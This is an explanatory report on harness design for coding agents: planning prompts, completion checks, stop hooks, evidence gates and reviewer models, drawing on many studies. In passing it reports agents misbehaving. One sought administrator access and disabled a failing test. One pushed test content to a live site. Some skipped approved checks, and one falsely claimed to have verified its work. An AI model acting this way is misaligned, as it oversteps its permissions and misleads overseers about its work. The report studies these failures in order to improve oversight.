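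The 30B model's edits showed no sign of improving with a plan. Of the runs that edited a file, about 43% solved the task without planning and 35% with it. As with the bare shell, the model may have reached an edit mainly on the easier tasks, but the whole gain seems to have come from more runs reaching an edit.

On Terminal-Bench, the 30B model again did better with planning, solving 13.5% of the tasks compared with 9.0% without it. The 120B model's success rate didn't change, and the two stronger models did slightly worse with planning. All of these differences could be due to chance.

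The agent has to write a plan before it does anything else, so it writes the first version without having opened a file. It bases that version on the bug report and whatever the model learned in training, and it can revise the plan later.

An experiment by Patel and colleagues suggests that this may be too early. They resumed failed runs with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol and varied when the plan arrived, and so how much the agent had found by then. On 161 tasks that they could test at every point, the agent solved 43 when the plan came a fifth of the way through the original run, and 56 when it came at the last reasoning step before the first edit to the project's code. On a larger set of 207 tasks, the agent solved 26 with only the later plan and 15 with only the earlier one. If timing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the evidence for waiting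 is only suggestive.

### How a plan can reduce checking

Planning cut the cost per task by about 30% for the 550B model and 32% for Mistral-Medium-3.5. The median run fell from 108 steps to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Fan and colleagues found that most of the dropped steps were checks the agents would otherwise have made after editing.

Fan and colleagues call those checks redundant. The success rates are consistent with this, since drops of 2.0 and 0.4 points could easily be chance. But they ran each version only once per task, so the larger drop could also be a real loss of ten tasks in 500. The benchmark also has hidden tests that catch a bad patch whether or not the agent checked it. A developer who skipped the checks and had no such tests would get a cheaper patch, but with less evidence that it works.

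The wording of the planning prompts may explain the change. They tell the agent to keep its list current but never mention testing. The harness's general instructions, which were the same in both versions, recommend running tests only "when appropriate". In the online shop, an agent might list three items: find `load_price`, return zero for a missing price, and summarise the change. Once it has ticked off all three, it may treat the task as finished without having looked at the checkout. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

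*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of leaving the check out of a plan. SWE-agent's standard prompt includes its developers' plan, which is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed, added or reordered steps and compared four models across 21,120 runs.

GPT-5-mini did much worse when the plan left out the validation step, which it normally uses to find and repair bad patches. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse, probably because it often skips validation anyway when it has no plan. Removing the whole plan lowered success for all four models, but Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than having no plan.

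DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for that conclusion. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction step, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs, and the harness eventually ended them. It failed in a similar way when they only added a request to summarise the changes at the end. Its poor results may therefore have little to do with the missing step.

Patel and colleagues also found that a bad plan can make a run more likely to fail. They resumed 178 successful runs from before the first edit. Ten failed without a plan and ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 26 failed with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a much weaker model. A gate that only checks that a plan exists would accept either model's plan.

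Repeating a plan can still help. When Liu and colleagues put the standard plan back into the prompt every five steps, success improved for all four models. Fan and colleagues' harness repeated the agent's plan even more often without raising success for the stronger models. The results may differ because SWE-agent's standard plan always included validation, whereas the agents in Fan and colleagues' harness chose their own steps. The models and harnesses also differed, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

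### Putting the check in the plan

A plan-then-verify prompt requires the agent to decide how it will check the result before it makes the change. For a coding agent, it might read:

```
Before you change anything, write a plan that states:
- which files you have read and what you learned from them
- what you will change
- how you will check the result: the command you will run,
  and what output would show that the change is wrong
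After the change, run the check and compare the output
with your plan. Do not report that you have finished
until you have done this.
```

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, uses a four-step prompt along these lines.

In the shop example, a useful plan would include trying to buy an item with no price and expecting the checkout to refuse. That check would fail after `load_price` starts returning zero. But the agent will think of this check only if it has read `checkout.py` or suspects that other code relies on the error. If it plans only to check that the catalogue page loads, the bad edit passes. The first item in the prompt is meant to reduce this risk by making the agent read the code before it chooses a check.

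A plan that names a command is also easy to audit, because a program can search the trajectory for that command after the last edit. It can't do this for a vague instruction such as "make sure everything works". But the agent can still skip the check or misreport the result unless the harness blocks it from finishing.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of requiring a check in the plan. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, says the "most pressing open question" is whether such files affect outcomes at all. It proposes comparing how quickly developers merge changes, and how often they later undo them, with and without a plan file.

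Liu and colleagues' test without the validation step comes close to a direct test, but the developers wrote that plan, and removing the step also removed the instruction to validate. A direct test could use Fan and colleagues' harness and add only a requirement that the plan name a check. Researchers would need to count the checks run after each edit as well as the tasks solved, because the success rate alone wouldn't show whether the agent ran the check it had named.

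### What happens after approval

The closest test of approved plans with stated checks compares two complete workflows. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to plan two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature in the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, a planning tool that Felder and colleagues built.

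In Waypoint, the agent must mark which of its assumptions are based on code it has read. For each of the others, it must either plan a check or state what would follow if the assumption were false. Each phase of the plan ends with success criteria. If a program can check a criterion, the agent names the command and the expected result, and later attaches evidence that the check passed. Criteria that need human judgement stay open until a person judges them.

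Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without help, and Felder and colleagues added 16 runs with no plan. All 48 runs passed every test of the required behaviour, so these tests can't show whether planning or approval improved the features. The tests also missed at least one serious omission. An agent following one of the built-in plans stopped after the server-side work and never made the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

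The two workflows differed more in whether the agents did what the developers had asked for during review:

| Measure | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average test cases added per run | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Runs that made an existing test fail | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

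Of the seven requests that agents ignored after using the built-in plan modes, six concerned planned tests, final verification or working in small increments. One developer asked the agent to copy the full feature request into the plan so it could check its work against every requirement. That check was the last step of the approved plan, but the agent finished without doing it.

It is unclear how much of Waypoint's better record comes from stating checks in the plan, because Waypoint also changed how developers reviewed the plan and what the agent had to record while carrying it out. Developers also made different requests, asking for tests, criteria or evidence 20 times in Waypoint and only 6 times in the built-in modes. The agents themselves supplied the evidence for the 161 criteria they marked complete, so those records are not an independent check.

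Users may also approve plans carelessly. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Waypoint got developers to intervene more, but reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes, including the agent's revision time, compared with 8.2 minutes in the built-in modes. Developers were then more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone. Their scores on a short quiz about the project and the plan were not significantly better, so their greater confidence is not good evidence that they understood what they had approved.

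## Checks that run when the agent says it has finished

In Felder and colleagues' study, one agent finished without the final check that its approved plan required. A harness can guard against this by running a check when the agent tries to stop. This adds a few steps to the end of the basic agent loop:

1. The agent sends a closing message, or calls a tool that marks the task as complete.
2. The harness holds the message and runs its check.
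3. If the check passes, the run ends.
4. If the check fails, the harness tells the agent what is missing and calls the model again.
5. The agent does more work and tries to stop again.
6. After a set number of refusals, the harness lets the run end anyway and records that the check never passed.

The check can be a checklist, a test run or an evidence gate. A checklist is only a reminder, so the agent can ignore it. If the harness runs the project's tests itself, the agent can't skip them. An evidence gate searches the trajectory for an observation that supports the agent's claim. In the shop example, it might require a checkout test that passed after the last change to `load_price`.

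### Stop hooks and their limits

In Claude Code, users can add a completion check as a stop hook, which runs whenever the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic, the hook can be a shell command, a question to a model or a sub-agent with its own tools. If a shell command blocks the stop, the agent receives the command's error text as the reason to continue. Another hook runs when the agent marks an item on its task list as done, so users can require passing tests for each item.

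Claude Code ends the turn after stop hooks have made the agent continue eight times in a row. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that reruns a failing test before each attempt to stop would never reach the limit. Anthropic therefore gives each hook a field that shows whether the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook. A hook that blocks only when this field is false blocks once and then lets the agent finish.

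Some conditions are impossible to meet, for example because the agent doesn't have permission to edit the file. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on repair tasks containing such obstacles. When only outside help could solve the problem, agents saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but about a third of runs still continued to the 80-step limit. One agent tried to gain administrator access and then disabled the failing test.

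Among agents with no completion gate, having a tool to ask a person for help cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. A gate that requires tests to pass could add to the pressure to work around an obstacle, so it should also accept a report explaining why the agent can't run them.

### LangChain's coding agent

LangChain's *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (February 2026) describes a completion check that the company added to its coding agent along with several other changes. The agent's success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 tasks, with GPT-5.2-Codex as the model throughout.

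LangChain used other agents to analyse the trajectories and suggest improvements. The most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. The team made these changes:

- A new prompt told the agent to plan, build, verify and fix. The verification step told it to run tests and compare the results with the request, not with its own code.
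- When the agent tried to finish, the harness reminded it to check its work against the task.
- At the start, the harness supplied a map of the directories and a list of available tools.
- Warnings about the time limit encouraged the agent to finish building and start verifying.
- After repeated edits to the same file, the harness suggested reconsidering the approach. In some earlier runs, the agent had tried more than ten small variations of an approach that didn't work.

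LangChain does not report testing each change separately, so the contribution of the completion reminder is unknown. The team also tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks it used to report the improvement. Some of the new instructions, such as a warning that automated tests would judge the work, particularly suited the benchmark. LangChain has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building and monitoring agents, including the one it used to record these runs.

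The agent scored lower with the model's maximum reasoning setting throughout (53.9%) than with the next setting down (63.6%), because runs timed out. The final version used maximum reasoning for planning and verification and the lower setting in between. A completion check also takes some of the allowed time.

LangChain also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with an earlier version of the harness, and the model scored 59.6%. The company says the score was lower because it hadn't repeated the work of studying failures and adjusting the harness for Claude. It gives no score for Claude with the original harness, so it is unclear whether the changes helped that model.

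### Testing the reminder on its own

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested completion messages without LangChain's other changes. They ran seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three runs per task. The harness sent one message when the agent first tried to stop, then accepted its next attempt to stop. In the early versions, it sent the message after 80% of the time limit if the agent was still working.

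| Message | Average change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Average change on SWE-bench Verified, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reread your changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run what you changed (three versions) | +2.6 to +4.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 |
| Run what you changed, early version | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| The task is not complete, keep working (two versions) | +2.1 to +4.0 | +4.1 to +5.3 |
| The task is not complete, early version | +6.0 | +6.2 |

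Asking the agent to reread its work barely helped, which fits the failure LangChain described. Most of the other differences between messages are too small to rank them reliably. Results for individual models varied much more. On Terminal-Bench, one version of the instruction to run the work raised Qwen3.8-Max's success rate by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7.

The message that the task was not complete was presented as the result of an automated verification pass, but the harness had not checked anything. On Terminal-Bench, the median agent took 12 to 19 more steps after this message, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after the request to reread. The message also raised the cost of a run by roughly 50% to 75%. Agents with correct solutions received it too, so some of the extra work was unnecessary and could have broken a working result.

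The early versions may have done better because some runs never reach a normal completion check. Kimi-K2.7-Code reached one in only 50% to 65% of its Terminal-Bench runs.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates on lines that contain an IP address. After an early rejection, it found that its pattern missed dates that came before the address, and fixed the pattern. In another task, Kimi-K2.7-Code responded to an early request to recheck by pushing test content to a live website. It left the content there and failed the task.

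Zhang and colleagues recommend against asking the main agent to recheck its own work at the end, because review by a separate model gave them larger or similar gains at lower cost.

### When the agent's own tests pass

A harness that runs the tests catches a mistake only if the tests can detect it. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used the benchmark's hidden tests to score patches the agents produced along the way. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent saw the project's tests pass. A gate that required only a passing test run would have accepted those patches.

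Some agents already do a lot of checking after their tests pass. Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent ran 18 more commands on average after its first passing test. In 80% to 87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. Stopping at the first pass would still have lowered its success rate by as much as 3.9 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

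Forcing another round of checks may therefore help an agent that stops without testing, but it may waste money or do harm if the agent has already tested its work. A harness can distinguish these cases by checking the trajectory for a recent test result before it requests another.

### Asking for evidence

An agent's claim that it has verified its work is weak evidence. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness. In its closing reports, the agent claimed that it had verified every requirement. In three cases, it had seen a discrepancy and blamed something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test script. The benchmark's grader then failed the work on the same point.

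A gate can ask for a recorded result instead. *Loop Engineering* (2026) defines a rule that also prevents an agent from relying on an old result. Let $R$ be the claims that a task $G$ requires, $E(G)$ the recorded evidence and $H(G)$ the current version of the work. The task can close only if

$$\forall q \in R\;\; \exists e \in E(G):\; \text{claim}(e)=q,\;\; \text{version}(e)=H(G),\;\; \text{result}(e)=\text{pass}$$

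Every required claim needs its own passing result for the current version. If the agent runs the checkout tests and then edits `prices.py` again, the earlier pass no longer counts. A passing test on the developer's computer also does not show that the live shop works, so that claim needs a separate result.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a gate of this kind for agents that answer questions from data. Suppose the agent is asked for total sales over three months. It must submit the total, the identifiers of the three tool results it used and the operation "sum". The harness checks that the tool calls succeeded and covered the right months, then adds up the figures itself and accepts the answer only if the totals match.

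Liu compared this gate with a stopping check modelled on existing agent software. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the gate accepted no unsupported answers and the other check accepted 40. Across these and another 66 runs that began with complete evidence, agents finished with a supported answer 97 times with the gate and 92 times with the other check. The gate added about 0.9 model turns and 4,650 tokens per run.

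The tasks were synthetic, and Liu specified in advance what each answer had to contain and which calculations were allowed. Writing such a specification for a bug fix is much harder, and the gate, like ECLoop, would miss anything left off its list.

### Evidence checks on terminal tasks

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured evidence checks on more varied work. The paper's system analyzes tasks that an agent solves only some of the time, searches other harnesses for useful ideas, and tests changes to its own harness.

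One idea came from audit-fence, an open-source library that rejects a claim unless the agent supplies supporting text that appears word for word in a recorded observation. Unlike a reminder to check, this rule makes the agent produce a quotation that a program can look up. But a matching quotation shows only that a tool returned the text, which may still be wrong. In one failed run, the agent used text recognition to read settings from an image and treated the result as verified. In a successful run, it enlarged parts of the image, tried several recognition settings and got a different value. The agent in the failed run could have passed the rule by quoting its recorded reading.

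Wang and colleagues developed a check instead of adopting that rule. It asks for a second method if the agent's claim rests on only one way of reading the source. It was the last of four checks they added to the harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The original harness only asked the agent to confirm that it had finished. Each new check can delay completion once per run.

They tested each version four times per task on the 100 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard, which they used to develop the checks, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each row keeps the checks from the rows above it:

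| Check added | Success rate, Terminal-Bench Hard | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, original harness | 56.8% | 72.2% |
| Run a verification command that the agent supplies | 57.8% | 77.8% |
| Ask for the exact command named in the task if the agent ran an alternative | 56.8% | 77.8% |
| Run the verification command when the agent confirms completion, and record the outcome | 57.5% | 79.5% |
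| Ask for a second method of reading a source | 64.0% | 75.3% |

With all four checks, the success rate was 7.3 points higher on the first benchmark and 3.1 points higher on the second. The share of Terminal-Bench Hard tasks that the agent solved on all four attempts rose from 37% to 51%. The effect of the last check is unclear because adding it coincided with a 6.5-point gain on one benchmark and a 4.2-point loss on the other.

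Ordinary variation could account for much of this. When Wang and colleagues first tested the version with all four checks on Terminal-Bench Hard, it passed 239 of 400 runs (59.8%), which would mean the last check added only 2.3 points. The 64.0% in the table comes from a later repeat with the same code. They didn't test an exact-quote rule, so these results don't show how well one would work.

### Testing whether a check changes behaviour

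Developers can test a completion check more directly by measuring the behaviour it is supposed to change. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers, calls this a behavioural evaluation. One of its examples asks an agent about the weather and tests whether the agent calls the web search tool, regardless of how it words the answer.

They suggest starting with one recent mistake, writing a test for the missing action, and running it in batches because a single run can be misleading. For an agent that finishes without testing its last edit, the test might be:

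```
last_edit = position of the last change to the code
last_test = position of the last completed test run
assert last_test > last_edit
```

The developer would run the same tasks with and without the completion check and compare how often the agent passes. Suppose the agent tests its final code in 20 of 50 runs without the check and 35 of 50 with it. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Detecting a small change in the success rate takes far more data. Yang and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 2-point difference between separate sets of runs would take about 1,200 tasks, more than twice the number in SWE-bench Verified.

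A strict test can also miss valid behaviour. If it accepts only the project's test command, it will fail an agent that instead starts the shop and tries to buy an item with no price. Mullen and Gunderman recommend more flexible checks for complex tasks, such as having a model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem. They use behavioural evaluations alongside full benchmarks.

If a check acts only when the agent tries to stop, one set of runs can also show how the check affects success. The harness saves the work at the agent's first attempt to finish, then runs the check as usual, and the developer scores both the saved and final versions. The saved version is what the agent would have submitted without the check, provided that the prompt didn't mention the check in advance. Comparing the two versions also shows how many correct solutions the agent broke after the harness told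 it to continue. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study early stopping, and for one of their rules it reduced the number of tasks needed to detect a 2-point difference from about 1,200 to 56.

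## A second model that reviews the agent's work

Instead of asking an agent to recheck its own work, a harness can pass the work to a separate reviewer, which Zhang and colleagues found more cost-effective. Reviewers differ in what they see, when they act and what happens when they disagree with the agent:

| Reviewer | What it sees | When it acts | What happens when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
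| Same model in a new conversation | The request and the result, but not the agent's reasoning | On the finished result | The agent receives the objections and tries again |
| Different model | The same, or the trajectory so far | On the finished result, or every few steps | The agent tries again, or the reviewer's answer replaces the agent's |
| Trained scorer | The trajectory and sometimes a proposed action | Before an action, or after several complete attempts | The harness runs another action or keeps another attempt |
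| Agent that can run the product | The running program and a list of requirements | After each stage of the work, or at the end | The agent receives a list of bugs to fix |

Anthropic offers a feature called outcomes, in which a reviewer, called the grader, works in a separate conversation from the agent's. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. The grader reports which criteria the work fails, and the agent uses that report for its next attempt. In the shop example, the grader would see the new `load_price` but not the agent's argument that returning zero is harmless.

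### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong. The reviewer flags a share *d* of the wrong results and a share *f* of the correct ones. After a flag, the agent repairs a share *r* of the wrong results and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = e\,d\,r - (1-e)\,f\,b$$

The first term counts the tasks gained and the second counts the tasks lost. A stronger agent has a smaller *e*, so the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct work it could break.

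*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured *d* and *f* for three Claude models. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests.

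At medium reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, rejected 20 and 7, counting unusable verdicts as rejections. Shen and colleagues didn't measure what agents do after a rejection, so the table below assumes that *r* and *b* are both 30%:

| Agent's failure rate without review | Change with Opus 5.5 as reviewer, in points | Change with Haiku 5.5 as reviewer, in points |
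|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.1 | +2.5 |
| 20% | +1.8 | −2.6 |
| 5% | −0.8 | −5.2 |

Both reviewers help the weak agent and harm the strong one. Setting the formula to zero gives the failure rate at which a reviewer breaks even:

$$e^{*} = \frac{f\,b}{d\,r + f\,b}$$

With *r* equal to *b*, the break-even point is about 10% for Opus and 35% for Haiku. The Opus figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 35 patches. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 19%, which would put the break-even point between 3% and 26%. The formula also treats *d* as fixed, although a stronger agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

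The result depends heavily on what the harness does with a rejected patch. If it sends the patch to a person instead of back to the agent, a false alarm takes some of that person's time but breaks nothing. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 wrong ones and 48 correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 90.9% would be correct, compared with 83.3% of all 1,000.

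### How far to trust the reviewer's verdict

No setting in this experiment caught more than 55% of the wrong patches. Opus caught 18 at low effort, 29 at medium and 30 at high. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without using any reasoning tokens, and six of those were wrong.

Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable decisions. Shen and colleagues used a model to check the tests, and it classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing only because of behaviour that the bug report didn't require. A reviewer who judged those patches by the report alone would be right to accept them.

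Opus may also have compared some patches with a fix it remembered from training. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the reports. When it appeared to rely on such a memory in a review, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder bugs could explain the difference, but it is still a reason to test reviewers on private code.

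Asking for a fuller review can cause more false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The share of wrong programs they accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. Some of the extra rejections may have been justified, because many of the rejected programs that counted as correct had real defects.

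Evidence from running the code seems to help reviewers more than a longer explanation. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six reviewers the benchmark's own test results along with the agent's trajectory. On 122 trajectories set aside for testing, five reviewers made fewer errors of both kinds, and two judged every trajectory correctly. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. A new bug doesn't come with those tests, however, and the researchers describe producing equally reliable checks as the main remaining problem.

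### Interrupting an agent during a run

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the whole effect of a reviewer, including what the agent did after a warning. They trained a small model, which they call a critic, to predict from the trajectory whether an agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold, the harness either undid the agent's last action or warned it that the action might lead to failure, but in neither case told it what was wrong.

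The critic was good at predicting failure. Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, it would rate the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. They nevertheless found that it usually lowered success on HotpotQA. It helped slightly on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents nearly always failed. The ranges cover four versions of the intervention:

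| Agent's model | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

On one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly without the critic. With the critic, the agent corrected 7 of its 42 wrong answers but got 11 of its 58 correct ones wrong. At those rates, the critic would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. On ALFWorld, the break-even failure rate in a 50-task trial was about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so Vasudev and colleagues correctly predicted a gain. The best result on the full set was a gain of 2.8 points.

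Vague warnings can cause the agent to lose answers. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", but after three interventions it submitted Chinese characters instead of English letters. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because the agent used up its steps reconsidering.

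Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself, so better predictions alone would not have solved the problem. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the harness intervened at random steps about as often as the critic did. Vasudev and colleagues found that the lost correct answers came from runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps, so they recommend not intervening that early.

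The paper's success rates are more reliable than its pooled counts of recoveries and losses. For MiniMax-M2.1, it counts 61 recoveries and 62 losses, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged, but it reports a 26-point drop. It also gives the ratio of loss rate to recovery rate as 7.3 to 1, while the rates in its table give about 3 to 1.

An accurate critic may only have learned which tasks are hard. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied failure predictors on SWE-bench Verified. A score based only on how many other models failed the same task ranked failed runs above successful ones 92% of the time. Predictors that read the trajectory did so about 62% of the time, and they added no measurable predictive value once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and the agent's model.

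A warning is unlikely to lead to a repair when the task is beyond the agent's ability. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of all failures came from tasks that none of the seven models solved. Shi and Assunção did not test Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but tasks like these could explain how a critic can predict failure well and still rarely help.

### Requiring evidence before the reviewer can overrule

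A harness can reduce the damage from false alarms by restricting what the reviewer may change. Ali (2026) tested this on policy choices in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*. An agent had to choose, from seven options, the one that was best for the group while respecting a strict limit that protected one person.

Ali compared two ways of using the same review. Under unrestricted review, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the agent's choice. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the choice only if the reviewer submitted figures showing that the agent's choice broke the rule and the recommended choice followed it. The harness checked those figures against the task's data.

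The first test used 96 correct choices and 96 that broke the rule, which allowed only one option in each task. With Qwen3-8B as the reviewer, the gate prevented eight wrong reversals and blocked two good repairs. The share of correct final choices rose from 93.8% to 96.9%, although an eight-to-two split could easily be due to chance. With Mistral-Small-24B, the gate prevented five wrong reversals and blocked no repairs.

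The gate mattered much more when several options obeyed the rule. Without it, each reviewer replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones, and the gate stopped all of these changes. Ali had supplied those choices, but the results were similar when Qwen3-8B made its own. It chose correctly in only 8 of 96 tasks. Unrestricted review corrected two mistakes but spoiled seven of the eight correct choices, while gated review corrected one mistake and spoiled none.

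The gate also blocks useful advice that has nothing to do with the rule. In a second set of tasks, the agent had to choose public projects within a budget. When its choice was allowed but not the best, unrestricted review found the best one more often than gated review did, by 51.0 points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral. This kind of gate suits a company that cares mainly about preventing forbidden actions, but is a poor choice when the agent usually follows the rules and makes mediocre decisions.

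Ali also tried giving the reviewer an explicit option to keep the agent's choice. Qwen then kept all 48 correct choices it reviewed, but it also kept 19 of 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices. So a developer can't assume that every reviewer will leave correct choices alone when given that option.

For code, the equivalent evidence could be a failing test. A reviewer that objected to the new `load_price` would have to supply a script that buys an unpriced item for free. The harness could run the script and reject the patch only if the purchase went through. This would stop many unfounded objections, but the harness would also ignore real problems that the reviewer couldn't reproduce.

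### The same model or a different one

Self-review has a poor record. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often became less accurate when they corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback, and the Self-Refine method did not improve results in Xu and colleagues' tests. Moving the review to a new conversation removes the agent's earlier arguments, but the reviewer still has the same training as the agent.

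Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in a total of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Review in a new conversation scored 28.6 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1, which was not significantly different, but repeating the review there lowered the score to 21.7. So a second review should have its own conversation, but the evidence that the first review should too is weak.

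A different model may find errors that the first reviewer missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two reviews by the model that wrote the material, each in a new conversation, caught 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

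*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models as reviewers and also found that models gained little from reviewing their own answers or those of related models, because they accepted too many wrong answers. A reviewer from another model family is a sensible choice if it is at least as capable as the agent, but little evidence supports using a weak one just because it is different.

### Scoring actions and finished attempts

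A trained scorer can avoid interrupting the agent by choosing among its finished attempts. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes one that reads a coding agent's whole trajectory, writes out its reasoning and predicts whether the bug is fixed. Its training began with a stronger model's explanations of why one attempt at a bug succeeded and another failed, then continued on many more attempts, with test results as the correct answers.

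Vasudev and colleagues calculated that using a perfect judge to pick the better of two HotpotQA runs would have raised success by 6.7 to 11.0 points. Interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have raised it by 4.0 to 7.7 points.

Real judges capture only part of this. *SWE-VERIFIER* compared several kinds of review on SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to an agent without review:

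| Review | MiniMax-M2.7, success and cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5%, 1.00× | 72.6%, 1.00× |
| Agent's model chooses among three finished attempts | 75.9%, 3.50× | 74.3%, 4.19× |
| Agent's model compares three actions at every step | 75.3%, 3.35× | 72.7%, 3.99× |
| Trained scorer compares actions at selected steps | 77.2%, 1.09× | 74.3%, 1.13× |

A judge that always picked the best of the three finished attempts would have reached 82.2% with MiniMax-M2.7 and 80.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the agent's own model as the judge, the agent achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

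The trained scorer in the last row has 4 billion parameters and works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as an edit or a submission.
2. The scorer predicts what the action will do and gives it a score.
3. If the score is high enough, the harness runs the action.
4. If the score is too low, the harness asks the agent for alternatives and runs the one that scores highest.

The scorer triggered requests for alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, which explains the low cost. The cost figures exclude the scorer because it runs on local hardware. Both gains are about 1.7 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence that selective review is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it solves more tasks.

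In an earlier trial, the agent was told that a reviewer would choose among its proposals and that it should make them varied. The success rate with MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 75.5% to about 70%. The agent also switched from exploring the project to fixing the bug at different times than usual, which suggests that inventing alternatives disrupted its work.

Weak agents have much more to gain from a reviewer. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a critic comment on the agent's trajectory every five or ten steps. The comments identified the agent's mistake and suggested a direction, unlike Vasudev and colleagues' warnings. Without a critic, the six agents tested solved only 3.0% to 21.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Small critics trained for this role raised those success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. A critic without this training lowered GPT-OSS-120B's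 success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%.

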